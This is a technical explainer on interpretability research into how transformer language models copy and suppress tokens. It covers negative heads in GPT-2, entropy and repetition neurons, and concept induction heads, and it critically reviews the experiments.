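When a sequence of random tokens repeats, copying always gives the correct next token. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, lower that token's logit even on these sequences, which they had also used to test the induction heads. Suppressing a copied word can improve a prediction when the copy is wrong, as in "love and love", but it can only worsen predictions on the repeated sequences.

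Olsson and colleagues had already found such anti-induction heads in large models. According to McDougall and colleagues, Olsson's group called them "anti-copying prefix search" heads because they seem to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared and make that less likely.

L10H7 doesn't need to search for a matching token itself, although that name suggests an induction head with the opposite effect. After "lamp seven river lamp", it can find "seven" from the induction heads' prediction alone. Both kinds of search lead to the same position, so the attention pattern on random tokens doesn't show which one a head uses. Removing the induction heads' output could show this, because a head that searches for predicted tokens should then attend to "seven" much less.

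McDougall and colleagues scored heads in several models for anti-induction on random tokens and for copy suppression on indirect-object (IOI) prompts. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores correlated strongly, and L10H7 had the highest score in GPT-2 small on both. The correlation excludes heads that do only one of the two, so it doesn't show that the behaviors always occur together.

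On the IOI prompts, the cost of the negative heads is easy to see in the isolated circuit:

| Negative heads present | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Both | 2.62 |
| Only L10H7 | 3.13 |
| Only L11H10 | 3.27 |
| Neither | 4.07 |

L10H7 alone lowers the logit difference by 0.94 and L11H10 alone by 0.80, but together they lower it by 1.45, less than the sum of 1.74. Copy suppression predicts this, because L11H10 has less left to suppress once L10H7 has lowered the logit for "Mary". The effect in the full model may be different.

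A single rule, copy suppression, accounts for all of this. The prediction comes largely from the induction heads on random tokens and from the name movers on IOI prompts, but L10H7 can suppress it in both cases without any information about the task. Researchers designed both tasks so that the answer is a token from the context, which makes them suited to showing where suppression hurts predictions, not where it helps. On ordinary web text, L10H7's direct effect slightly improves the model's predictions on average.

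The rule also helps explain why L10H7's effect on the logit difference turned positive in the IOI study after Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers. Once the name movers no longer promote "Mary", a head that suppresses predictions lowers "Mary" less and can end up lowering "John" more. If the head always opposed the indirect object, its effect would have stayed negative.

### Three theories of why negative heads form

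Wang and colleagues guessed that negative heads help the model hedge, so that it avoids a very high loss when it is wrong. McDougall and colleagues develop this idea into one of three theories, all of which they call speculative.

The argument for hedging is that extra confidence brings diminishing returns because the loss is logarithmic. Suppose a model gives a token a probability of 98%, and the token is right 98% of the time. Raising the probability to 99% lowers the loss by 0.010 when the token is right. But it also halves the probability left for all other tokens, which raises the loss by 0.69 when the token is wrong. On average, the extra confidence raises the loss by about 0.004. Training could therefore favor a head that lowers overconfident predictions like this one.

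McDougall and colleagues tested whether L10H7 makes GPT-2 less confident by subtracting each head's output from the final logits and measuring the change in entropy. Entropy is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens. Most heads lower it, but L10H7 raises it more than any other head, and L11H10 and L8H10 also raise it noticeably.

They also measured calibration, which is how well the model's probabilities match how often it is right. Their overconfidence score is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model and 1 for a model that is always certain. They write in a chart caption that L10H7 decreases overconfidence, but in the text they write that removing its direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. These claims conflict, because removing a head that decreases overconfidence should make the model more confident. The entropy result agrees with the caption, so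 the sentence in the text most likely has the direction reversed.

Even with the direction settled, these measurements are weak evidence for the theory. Lowering a leading prediction usually spreads out the probabilities, whatever the reason the head formed. L10H7 also acts mainly on words from the context, which would be strange if it corrected overconfidence in general. Entropy neurons in the final MLP layer can change the model's confidence without L10H7. McDougall and colleagues propose a better test, which is to check whether the wrong token had a probability close to 1 in the predictions that a negative head improves most, ideally just as the head forms.

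The second theory is that negative heads correct naive copying. Most words are more likely to appear in a text if they have appeared in it before. Early heads might learn this pattern and promote words from the context even where they don't fit, as in "love and love". Negative heads could then form to correct these mistakes. If so, they should appear in training around the time other heads start to copy.

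The third theory concerns tied embeddings, GPT-2's use of one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. If e_t is the vector for the current token t, the part of the residual stream that comes straight from the embedding contributes this much to the logit of t as the next token, ignoring LayerNorm:

e_t · e_t = ‖e_t‖²

In a model that uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, the dot product of a token's embedding with itself is always positive, so before any layer has acted, the model tends to predict the current token again. Negative heads could have formed to cancel this tendency. If so, a negative head should attend mostly from each token to itself early in training, which researchers could check in saved checkpoints.

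Copy suppression doesn't require tied embeddings, because McDougall and colleagues also found it in Pythia models, which don't tie theirs. It was weaker there, and the strongest negative heads they found were in GPT-2 small and in GPT-2-style models from Stanford, all of which have tied embeddings. Tying may therefore strengthen the effect, although these model families differ in other ways too. Negative heads also don't require dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training), because the Pythia models were trained without it.

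The function words that L10H7 fails to suppress don't help decide between the three theories, because all three predict these exceptions. Naive copying predicts them because seeing "the" once is little evidence that it will come next. The other two theories predict them because function words have shorter vectors in GPT-2, so the model may predict these words less confidently, and the self-repeating term ‖e_t‖² is smaller for them.

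McDougall and colleagues add that the reason a head forms may differ from how it reduces the loss in the trained model. L10H7 could have begun by cancelling an effect of tied embeddings and later become useful for suppressing copied words in general. Studying only the finished model can't rule this out.

### Copying appears before suppression

Dahiya and Blondin followed the IOI task through training in Pythia, a family of models with saved checkpoints. Early in training, the models temporarily prefer the wrong name. At the lowest point, Pythia-160M gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John" on only 31.7% of prompts, well below the 50% expected by chance. The model keeps getting better at predicting ordinary text during this period. Nine other training runs of the same model, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, also show the dip.

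The term "wrong preference" could mislead, because at this stage the model gives both names a low probability. In Pythia-160M, the repeated name gets an average probability of 2.4% and the correct one 1.2%, and on almost 99% of prompts the most likely next token is neither name.

To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin looked for heads that made the correct name less likely. They then tested the same heads on new prompts, replacing the heads' outputs at the end of each prompt with averages from prompts in which no name repeats. This raised the logit difference by 0.80 in Pythia-160M, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model. A stricter measure, which also requires the correct name to gain on an unrelated third name, was clearly positive only in the two smaller models.

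A second experiment tested whether these heads copy the repeated name or merely respond to the repetition. The researchers changed only what the heads read at the first "John", replacing it with what they would have read if a different name had been there. In Pythia-160M, the logit of the repeated name fell by 2.0 and the logit of the substituted name rose by 2.3. The heads' contribution therefore depends on which name they read, which is good evidence of copying.

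The heads copy the name from the first "John" itself, whereas an induction head matching on "John" would attend to the word after it. This copying therefore isn't induction in the strict sense, and the study is evidence about suppressing copied words in general rather than the output of induction specifically.

To look for suppression, Dahiya and Blondin then found the head in each trained model whose replacement most weakened the preference for the right name. They traced that head back through training to the lowest point of the dip.

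| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing head | L8H9 | L12H12 | L11H0 |
| Attention to the second "John": lowest point → end of training | 0.009 → 0.934 | 0.062 → 0.336 | 0.014 → 0.527 |
| Output towards the logit of "John": lowest point → end of training | −0.03 → −6.22 | −0.005 → −2.10 | −0.03 → −7.27 |
| Logit difference at the lowest point | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
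| The same, with the head's final weights inserted | 0.85 | 1.88 | 0.98 |

At the lowest point, these heads barely attend to the repeated name and do almost nothing to suppress it. Giving the early model that one head's final weights is enough to make it favor the right name on average at all three sizes. This closes between 35% and 68% of the gap to the finished model, so other parts must also improve. With the head removed, the finished Pythia-160M still favors the right name on 78% of prompts, and the larger two do so on at least 90%.

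In a separately trained 160M model with more frequent checkpoints, copying was first reliably harmful at step 1,800, but a group of suppressing heads was not reliably helpful until step 6,000. In two GPT-2 models from Stanford, the heads that would later suppress the repeated name had almost no effect at step 1,500 but mattered at the end of training.

Copying appeared before the correction, which fits the naive-copying theory better than the other two. However, McDougall and colleagues had suggested that the two would appear at the same time, and the correction came after a delay. Pythia doesn't tie its embeddings, so these heads developed without tied embeddings. A probability of 2.4% is also far from the near-certainty that the overconfidence theory requires. This is only suggestive, because the heads learned from all of the training text, where the model may have been much more confident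 about other copied words.

Dahiya and Blondin don't claim to have explained why suppression develops after copying. Suppression may become useful only once something promotes the repeated name, or the order may come from the training data. They suggest changing the data, or slowing the growth of copying during training, to see whether suppression changes too.

### Are these the same kind of head?

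The comparison with L10H7 is problematic because GPT-2's negative heads make "Mary", the right answer, less likely, while the Pythia heads make "John", the wrong answer, less likely.

This difference alone doesn't make them different kinds of head. Both make the name they attend to less likely, and which name that is could depend on what earlier layers predict. Suppressing that prediction hurts when the earlier layers favor "Mary" and helps when they favor "John". L10H7 switched from harmful to helpful when the name movers were removed.

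The attention pattern is a better reason for doubt. The Pythia heads attend from the last position to the second "John", just as GPT-2's S-inhibition heads do to steer the name movers away from that name. Dahiya and Blondin chose their heads by the total effect of replacing them, which includes any such steering, so L8H9 could be an S-inhibition head that also lowers "John" directly. L8H10 in GPT-2 may be a precedent, since it is one of the four S-inhibition heads and one of the three heads that McDougall and colleagues single out for raising the entropy.

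Someone could test this by removing the heads that promote "John" from a fully trained Pythia model. If L8H9 suppresses predictions, it should then attend less to the second "John". If its attention stays the same, it is probably responding to the repetition, and its growth during training would be weak evidence about why L10H7 exists.

### Do negative heads suppress falsehoods or all copying?

Negative heads could serve a more useful purpose by keeping false statements in the text from overriding facts the model has learned. Ortu and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model can either copy "Indonesian" or answer from memory. In GPT-2 small, the two heads that favored the fact most were L10H7 and L11H10. The heads that favored the false statement most were the three name movers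 and L10H10, one of their backups. The same two groups of heads oppose each other on the IOI prompts.

Ortu and colleagues proposed that the heads favoring the fact suppress the copying of false statements. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, repeated their experiments and tested this against the simpler explanation that the heads suppress copying in general. Both groups multiplied a head's attention from the last position to the stated answer by a factor α:

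A′(last position, stated answer) = α · A(last position, stated answer)

An α of 1 leaves the model unchanged. With 10,000 prompts, all of which GPT-2 answers correctly without the false statement, Campregher and colleagues changed L10H7 and L11H10 and counted how often the model gave the fact:

| α | Factual answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 4.1% |
| 5 | 50.3% |
| 10 | 52.7% |
| 100 | 0.7% |

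At α = 100, the model mostly gave neither the factual answer nor the false one. When randomly chosen heads in the same layers were changed instead, with α up to 10, the model still mostly repeated the false statement, so the gain in factual answers depends on these two heads.

Both explanations predict this gain. To distinguish between them, Campregher and colleagues replaced the false statement in each prompt with the true one. If the heads suppress only falsehoods, strengthening them should now make little difference. Instead, GPT-2's share of correct answers fell below 90% at α = 5 and below 70% at α = 10. Strengthening Pythia-6.9B's own fact-favoring heads also lowered its share below 70% at α = 10, and most of its wrong answers were words such as "the" or "also".

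The result favors general copy suppression. Multiplying attention by ten is a drastic change, but it only scales the head's existing attention, so it doesn't force the head to suppress whatever is there. If a head's attention to true statements were near zero, it would still be very small after the multiplication. The heads must therefore attend to true statements to some extent, though the experiment doesn't rule out a partial preference for false ones.

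The heads don't seem to recall facts either. In 62% of GPT-2's prompts, the right answer is part of the subject, so the model could take it from the text without recalling it. At α = 10, GPT-2 gave the right answer in 71% of these prompts but in only 23% of the others. In 45% of the others, it gave neither the right answer nor the false one. Suppressing "Indonesian" makes other answers more likely, but something else has to supply the right one. The gap was smaller in Pythia-6.9B, which is much larger and stores more facts.

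GPT-2 favors the copied answer more when the question repeats the statement's sentence structure. When the structures matched, the unmodified model gave the fact in 10 to 412 of the 10,000 prompts, depending on the structure. When they differed, it gave the fact in 259 to 2,186. Campregher and colleagues suggest that induction is stronger when the structure repeats, which would also explain why those prompts needed a larger α for the best result, but they didn't measure the induction heads directly.

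A single general rule may be too simple for larger models. In GPT-2, L10H7 and L11H10 favored the fact for every common type of answer, though by different amounts. In Pythia-6.9B, the effects of many heads depended much more on the type of answer. L24H5 favored the false statement when the answer was a place and the fact when it was a language. Its average effect over all prompts was close to zero, so a search based on averages would have missed the head.

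## How do MLP layers change a copied prediction?

An MLP layer can change how confidently the model predicts a token after an induction head has copied it. It can also prepare the vectors that the head compares and copies. It cannot copy a token from elsewhere in the text, because it processes each position separately.

### Before copying

GPT-2 small can still do the IOI task after losing any one of its later MLP layers, but removing all eleven lowers its logit difference to −1.1, so it prefers "John" to "Mary". Wang and colleagues found that removing only the first MLP layer, MLP0, has a similar effect.

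MLP0 probably matters so much because it works as part of the token embedding. McDougall and colleagues found in their study of L10H7 that later layers seem to identify tokens from MLP0's output instead of the original embedding.

If later heads depend on MLP0 to identify tokens, replacing its output with its average makes "Mary" and "John" hard to tell apart at every position. The collapse in performance then shows that the rest of the circuit needs the names as input, but it isn't evidence that MLP0 helps choose between them.

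The result for the other eleven layers is harder to interpret. Their functions may overlap, so that the others compensate when any one is missing. But averaging eleven layers at once is drastic and might disrupt almost any task. It also combines layers at different points in the circuit: MLPs 1 to 4 come before the main induction heads, MLPs 5 to 7 can change those heads' output before it reaches an S-inhibition head, and MLPs 9 to 11 come after the first name movers. Removing one group at a time would show where the MLPs contribute.

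The negative sign is also puzzling, since a model that couldn't distinguish the names should average about zero. One possible reason is that "John" occurs twice, so heads that copy names indiscriminately promote it more.

Induction may not require an MLP, even if an induction head gets its inputs through one. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer models on sequences of ten states, where the probability of each next state depended only on the current one. When the training data included enough different sets of probabilities, an induction head formed in the second layer and averaged over the states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current state.

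Replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average showed that the induction head's queries, keys and values came mainly through the first MLP. But an induction head also developed in a version of the model without that MLP, and in a simplified model with only attention. The heads in GPT-2 that read the output of its first MLP (MLP0) could also have developed without it.

### Neurons that switch a head off

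Some MLP neurons control whether a head copies anything at all. An induction head that finds no match attends to the first token, where it reads almost nothing. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, describe "attention deactivation neurons" that push heads into this state. The neuron adds a vector to the residual stream, and that vector changes the head's query so that it matches the first token's key better. They search for such neurons with the score

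h = (W_Q w_out) · k_first

Here w_out is the neuron's output vector scaled to length 1, W_Q is the head's query matrix, and k_first is the first token's key. The larger h is, the more the neuron raises the head's attention score for the first token.

Attention weights have to sum to one, so raising the first token's attention score takes attention away from every other token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an induction head puts 80% of its attention on "seven" and 20% on the first token. If a neuron raises the first token's score by 2, that token's weight relative to "seven" grows about sevenfold. The head then puts 35% of its attention on "seven" and 65% on the first token, so it copies "seven" less than half as strongly.

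Induction heads often attend to the first token, so neurons of this kind could plausibly regulate them. But a high h doesn't show what kind of head a neuron controls. To find a neuron that switches off induction, researchers could compute h for neurons in earlier layers and heads that do well on the random-token tests, such as L5H1 and L5H5 in GPT-2 small. They could then activate the best candidates on repeated text and check whether the copying stops.

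### How an entropy neuron lowers confidence

After a head has copied a token, the final MLP layer can still change the model's confidence. It does this partly through entropy neurons, which strongly affect the entropy of the output but barely affect the ranking of tokens.

Entropy neurons have large output weights but hardly affect the logits directly. This is odd, because training penalizes large weights, so a neuron should keep them only if they do something useful. Stolfo and colleagues' explanation starts with the unembedding matrix, which maps about a dozen of the 768 directions in GPT-2 small's residual stream almost to zero. Its singular values, which measure how much it scales each direction, drop close to zero around the 755th. Stolfo and colleagues call the space these directions span an effective null space, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively into it.

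The final LayerNorm does respond to these directions. It divides the whole stream by its standard deviation before the unembedding, so anything that makes the stream larger shrinks everything else in proportion. If a neuron adds a vector v in the null space, roughly perpendicular to the rest of the stream, the standard deviation grows from σ to

σ′ = √(σ² + ‖v‖² / 768)

and all the logits shrink by about the same factor:

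new logits ≈ (σ / σ′) · old logits

In an invented example, only three tokens can follow "lamp seven river lamp". Suppose the stream has length 3 and the neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 4. The new length is 5, so the logits shrink to 3/5 of their former size.

| Next token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seven | 5 | 87% | 3 | 72% |
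| river | 3 | 12% | 1.8 | 22% |
| the | 1 | 2% | 0.6 | 7% |

"Seven" is still the top prediction, but by a smaller margin. The effect is the same as raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more varied. Copy suppression by L10H7 would instead lower only the logit of "seven", which could put "river" ahead of it.

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated this with the LayerNorm scale fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it.

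This also explains why the usual tools miss these neurons. The logit lens would show almost nothing for them, because they act by rescaling the other components' outputs.

The LayerNorm scale accounts for about 80% of entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. Dropout may be one reason for this difference. Of two versions of Pythia-160M, the one trained with dropout had a more pronounced null space. The study didn't test whether dropout also produces stronger entropy neurons.

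### Entropy neurons on repeated text

Stolfo and colleagues then studied these neurons during induction. They took 100-token passages from C4, a large collection of web text, and repeated each passage once. (They give the number of passages as 100 in the main text and 500 in the appendix.) GPT-2 small's loss and entropy fell sharply in the second copy, as expected of a model that copies well. Four of the six entropy neurons also changed their activity substantially. The entropy neurons changed the most of all the neurons in the final layer.

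In the next experiment, the researchers undid this change one neuron at a time by clipping the neuron's activation during the second copy to its average from the first. Neuron 11.2378 (layer 11, neuron 2378) had by far the largest effect. Clipping it cut the entropy by up to 70%, so this neuron normally keeps the model much less certain than it would be from the copied evidence alone.

Clipping 11.584 or 11.2123 had the opposite effect and slightly raised the entropy, so these two neurons normally sharpen the prediction. That may seem odd for neurons that write into the null space, but the vector v needn't be perpendicular to what is already there. In general, the squared length of the stream after the addition is

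‖x + v‖² = ‖x‖² + 2 x·v + ‖v‖²

If v points against something that other components wrote into the null space, the middle term is negative and the stream can get shorter, which would make all the logits grow. This is one possible explanation for the two neurons, and measuring x·v for each would test it.

The 70% figure is the largest reduction, not the average, and it is relative to an entropy that was already low. The copied token is always right in these sequences, so extra uncertainty can only make the prediction worse, as with the negative heads.

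The neuron's benefit is easier to see on ordinary text. Clipping 11.2378 slightly lowers the loss on predictions that are already good but greatly raises it on confident mistakes. In one example, after "Mes", the model confidently but wrongly predicts "otherapy", and the neuron activates and limits the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B shows the same trade-off.

The effect during induction is also smaller in natural text. Stolfo and colleagues collected 1,000 sequences from C4 in which a six-token phrase recurs. Clipping neuron 11.2378 on these sequences lowered the entropy by up to 20%.

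Another neuron, 11.2870, raises the entropy at the start of a repeat, when it is still unclear whether the text will continue as before. After "Mr. Smith … Mr.", for example, the next name could easily be different. The neuron is mainly active on the first few tokens and becomes less active as the match gets longer, so it plays a larger part in six-token phrases than in repeats of 100 tokens.

### How the neurons depend on induction heads

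These changes could have come from anything that differs between the first and second copies. To test whether induction heads cause them, Stolfo and colleagues forced L5H1, L5H5 and L6H9, alone and in combination, to attend only to the first token, which effectively switches them off. For comparison, they used heads in layers 5 and 6 that also attend to the first token much of the time but don't do induction.

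Switching off L5H1 lowered the average activation of neuron 11.2378 from about 9 to about 4. Switching off L5H5 and L6H9 made little difference alone, but switching them off together with L5H1 lowered the activation further, close to its level in the first copy. Switching off the comparison heads had little effect. This is good evidence that the neuron's activity depends on induction heads, mainly L5H1.

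It also limits what we can conclude about the indirect-object task, because L5H1 isn't in the circuit for that task and responds mainly to longer matches. A single repeated name should therefore activate 11.2378 much less than a repeated passage does.

The neuron might respond to the particular token the heads copy, or to a general signal that induction has occurred, which the heads write whatever the token is. To distinguish between these possibilities, the researchers replaced a head's output with its average over the second copies. The average keeps what the head writes on every repeat but removes information about the specific token.

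Averaging L5H1's output in this way lowered the activation of neuron 11.2378 only from about 9 to about 8. The average output preserved about four fifths of the head's contribution, measured relative to switching the head off. Most of that contribution therefore seems to be independent of the token.

Stolfo and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. One reason for caution is that adding the average output during the first copy of the text barely activated the neurons. If that signal were enough by itself, the neurons should have responded as though the text were repeating. The researchers suggest that the neurons may also need a signal from duplicate-token heads, but they did not test this.

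A second complication is that the induction heads seem to affect most of these neurons indirectly. The dot product of an earlier component's output with a neuron's input weights measures how much that component directly raises or lowers the neuron's activation. By this measure, induction heads contributed strongly to 11.2870 but not to the other five neurons, whose largest direct contributions came from L11H8 and MLPs 8 to 10. The induction heads' direct effect was often negative, even though switching them off lowered the activation.

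Something in between must therefore turn a negative contribution into a positive one. MLPs 8 to 10 and L11H8 are the obvious candidates, but nobody has traced the connections between them. Path patching from L5H1 through each candidate would show whether the signal passes through it.

A simpler explanation for some of the results might be that the neuron responds to the model's confidence in general, which rises during induction. When one head's output is replaced with its average, the other induction heads can still copy, so the model could remain confident and the neuron active. Comparing the neuron's activity on repeated text with its activity on text without repetition, where the model is equally confident, would help to separate the two explanations.

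### Token-frequency neurons

The final layer also contains neurons that move the model's output toward or away from the overall token frequencies in the training text, which are a sensible default when the model has no better information. Stolfo and colleagues found that these neurons change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Unlike entropy neurons, they act on the logits directly.

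Neuron 23.417 in Pythia-410M suppresses common tokens. The model tends to predict these tokens even more often than they occur, so suppressing them moves its output closer to the frequencies at which tokens occur. On ordinary text, the neuron makes the model less confident.

On repeated text, it has the opposite effect and makes the model more confident. Its activity increases during the second copy, and clipping it raises the entropy. One reason could be that copied tokens are often rare. Suppressing common tokens increases the lead of a rare top prediction but reduces the lead of a common one.

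### Answering from a document

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common use of copying, a system finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with a question. Like most uses of copying, RAG doesn't involve passages repeated word for word. *INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev et al., 2026) tested whether induction heads still activate entropy neurons in this setting, using openly available models of 4 to 13 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

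They ran three experiments on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short texts:

- Removing the five strongest induction heads raised both the loss and the entropy more than removing five random heads did. The researchers used only correct answers on which the induction heads seemed most active.
- Removing the same five heads also reduced the activity of the entropy neurons in all three models tested. Random heads made almost no difference.
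- Removing 30 entropy neurons lowered the entropy of the answers, while removing 50 random neurons from the same layer hardly changed it.

Induction heads therefore raise the model's confidence by copying the answer and lower it by activating entropy neurons. Removing the heads makes the model less certain overall, so copying has the larger effect. The experiments measure how the heads affect the neurons separately from how the neurons affect entropy, so they don't show how much of the entropy comes from the heads acting through these neurons. The researchers also chose the neurons only by how evenly they affect the logits, without checking how much they write into the null space.

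Their measure of whether an induction head is active has a weakness too. They call it SinkRate, and for positions j in the prompt it amounts to

SinkRate = max over j of (1/n) · Σ A(i, j), summed over the n positions i in the answer

A high value means the head attends to the same place throughout the answer, as inactive heads do. A head that is copying a phrase shifts its attention along the text and scores lower. But if the answer is a single token, a head that puts all its attention on the right word scores 1, the same as an inactive head. This makes the measure less reliable for short answers, such as those in CoQA.

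Developers often treat high entropy as a warning that an answer may be a hallucination, meaning here that the documents don't support it. This causes false alarms if entropy neurons raise the entropy even when the model copies correctly. Kuleshova and colleagues therefore multiply the entropy by the SinkRate, which weakens the warning when induction heads are active. Across four datasets, their method usually matched or beat the best alternative, with relative gains of up to 7.8%.

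That success is only weak evidence for the mechanism, and the ablations are better evidence. Unsupported answers had a higher SinkRate to begin with, so the measure would add useful information even if entropy neurons had no role.

### Do entropy neurons stop a model from copying?

A model can become less confident in a copied token without changing its answer. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) looked for changed answers using prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". The model can copy "Japanese", answer "English" from memory or say something else. They replaced each selected entropy neuron's activation with its average and counted how many answers changed.

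In Phi-1.5, 12 neurons were removed from the final MLP layer, less than 0.2% of the layer. The table shows how often an answer then became a copy, alongside the average for 100 random sets of neurons.

| Original answer | Became a copy without entropy neurons | Became a copy without random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Neither | 2.5% | 0.3% |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying and help determine whether the model uses context or memory. The direction of the effect supports the first claim, but the second looks too strong for Phi-1.5. Most of the shift towards copying came from answers that had matched neither source, and only one in 250 answers from memory changed. They also report shifts towards copying of 6.2% in Llama-3-8B, 3.3% in GPT-2 and 2% in Pythia-1.4B. In Pythia and Mistral-7B, the total number of changed answers differed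 less clearly from the number changed by removing random neurons.

The mechanism should produce small numbers, because the models always gave their most likely next token, and shrinking all logits by the same factor leaves that token in first place. An answer can change only if the neurons do more than rescale the logits. For example, they may have a small direct effect on the logits, and the final LayerNorm can add a constant that doesn't shrink with the rest. Either could change which token ranks first when the top two are nearly tied. On this evidence, entropy neurons mostly control the model's confidence in a copied token, and only occasionally whether it copies.

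### Neurons that promote repetition

Other neurons seem to push predictions in the same direction as induction heads. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same phrase. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, collected 1,000 texts in which this happened. They compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average over the 30 tokens after. They call the neurons with the largest increase repetition neurons.

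They then tested whether Llama-3.1-8B needs these neurons to recognize patterns. The model was given ten labelled examples and had to classify whether a new sequence followed the pattern. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in recall (the share of real patterns that the model identified).

| Example of the pattern | Without 250 middle-layer neurons | Without 250 late-layer neurons | Without 31 induction heads |
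|---|---|---|---|
| X H X H | −4 | −43 | −77 |
| V D D D | −2 | −56 | −77 |
| X B V B X | −7 | −68 | −75 |
| grape shark (fruit, animal) | −2 | −38 | −53 |
| pumpkin scooter (vegetable, vehicle) | −5 | −59 | −63 |

The late neurons clearly matter for this task, but recall on real patterns can fall either because the model no longer recognizes them or because it has become more inclined to answer "no pattern". The second reason seems to explain part of the drop, because recall on sequences without a pattern tended to rise. Without the induction heads, for instance, it rose by 15 points on the first task.

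When Doan and colleagues removed both the late neurons and the induction heads, recall fell by more than 90% on three of the five tasks. They take this as a sign of a cascade, in which induction heads detect the pattern and then activate the repetition neurons. But in a strict cascade, the neurons would only pass on the heads' signal, so removing them as well should make little difference once the heads are gone. The extra loss suggests that the neurons also get information from elsewhere, or that some induction heads remained. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these roles from performance alone. Unlike Stolfo and his co-authors, who studied entropy neurons, they did not measure whether the neurons become less active without the heads.

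The differences between layers may be useful in practice. Removing induction heads or late repetition neurons made the model less repetitive, but it also damaged its ability to learn from examples. Removing the middle-layer neurons reduced repetition with much less damage. When the model translated Czech, German and Chinese into English, removing these neurons changed its BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality out of 100, by less than one point. Removing the late neurons lowered the score by 3.6 to 12 points.

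## How do models copy words and names made of several tokens?

Every name in Wang and colleagues' IOI prompts is a single token. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task partly because this makes it easy to score. Most names are longer. In a standard test set of labelled names, 87% took at least two tokens with Pythia's tokenizer, and the median was three (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025, *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*).

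The bird name "waxwing" can split into three tokens, "w", "ax" and "wing". An ordinary induction head can copy it, but only one token at a time. Suppose a text mentions "a small waxwing" and later reaches the word "small" again:

| Current token | Where the induction head attends | Token it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| small | "w", which followed the earlier "small" | w |
| w | "ax", which followed the earlier "w" | ax |
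| ax | "wing", which followed the earlier "ax" | wing |

Each step requires a new match. The procedure doesn't depend on the three tokens forming a word, so it also works for three random tokens.

A head could instead copy the whole word at once. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models have such heads, called concept induction heads, as well as token induction heads. At the second "small", a concept head would attend to "wing", where the model has already seen the full word, and copy a representation of the bird. Later layers would then have to turn that representation into "w", "ax" and "wing".

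The account's name comes from research on reading, where psychologists distinguish two routes, sounding out a word and recognizing it as a whole. A patient who had lost the first route after a brain injury read "canary" as "parrot".

### Testing the second token

Both kinds of head should make "w" more likely after "small", so the first token cannot distinguish them. Feucht and colleagues therefore measured the effect on the second token, in four steps:

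1. They built a prompt from random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", then a line break, the same random tokens again, and finally "w".
2. In a second version, they replaced everything before the line break with other random tokens, which left no "waxwing" to copy.
3. They ran the model on the second version but restored one head's output from the first. They did this only at the last random token, just before the final "w".
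4. They measured how much this raised the probability of "ax" after "w".

The head writes its output before the model reaches "w". If that output contains information only about the next token, "w", it adds little, because the prompt supplies "w" anyway. To make "ax" more likely, the output has to contain information about the rest of the word.

With c₂ as the word's second token, the score of a head h is

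concept copying(h) = average of [P(c₂ with h restored) − P(c₂ without)]

The average covers 1,024 names and other subjects from a dataset of factual statements. For token copying, random tokens r₁, r₂ and so on take the place of the word, and the score uses the first of them:

token copying(h) = average of [P(r₁ with h restored) − P(r₁ without)]

The two scores picked out mostly different heads. Across all heads, they were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b and negatively correlated in Llama-2-7b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

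Single heads have very small effects. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b, L14H1, scored 0.0011, which means it raised the probability of the second token by about a tenth of a percentage point. Its score was still roughly ten times that of the next head. The scores are useful for ranking heads, but the case for a separate route depends more on the effect of removing many heads together.

A head might also raise c₂ because it copies several tokens at a time, whether or not they form a word. As a control, Feucht and colleagues measured the effect on r₂, the second random token. In all four models, the largest effects were at most a third as large as for real words and names.

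They call this preliminary evidence, and part of the gap could come from measuring probabilities rather than logits. After "w", the token "ax" is usually more plausible than an arbitrary token, so the same change in logit has a larger effect on its probability. For example, adding 0.1 to a token's logit raises a probability of 1% by about 0.1 percentage points, but a probability of 0.1% by only about 0.01 percentage points. Comparing changes in logits would remove this difference.

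The concept heads were concentrated in the early-middle layers, while the token heads were more scattered and more often in late layers. The scoring method may explain some of this difference. A concept head writes at one position, but the score measures its effect at the next position, so a later attention head has to carry the information across. A head in the last layer therefore can't score above zero, even if it copies whole words.

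### Why concept heads attend to the end of a word

A model processes text from left to right, so the position of "w" contains no information about "ax" or "wing". Of the three positions, only the last, "wing", can combine information from all three tokens.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how Llama-2-7b combines the pieces of a word. They artificially split words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, such as "poor" into "po" and "or", or "error" into "err" and "or". In layer 1, attention brings information about the first piece to the position of the second, where the MLP combines the two.

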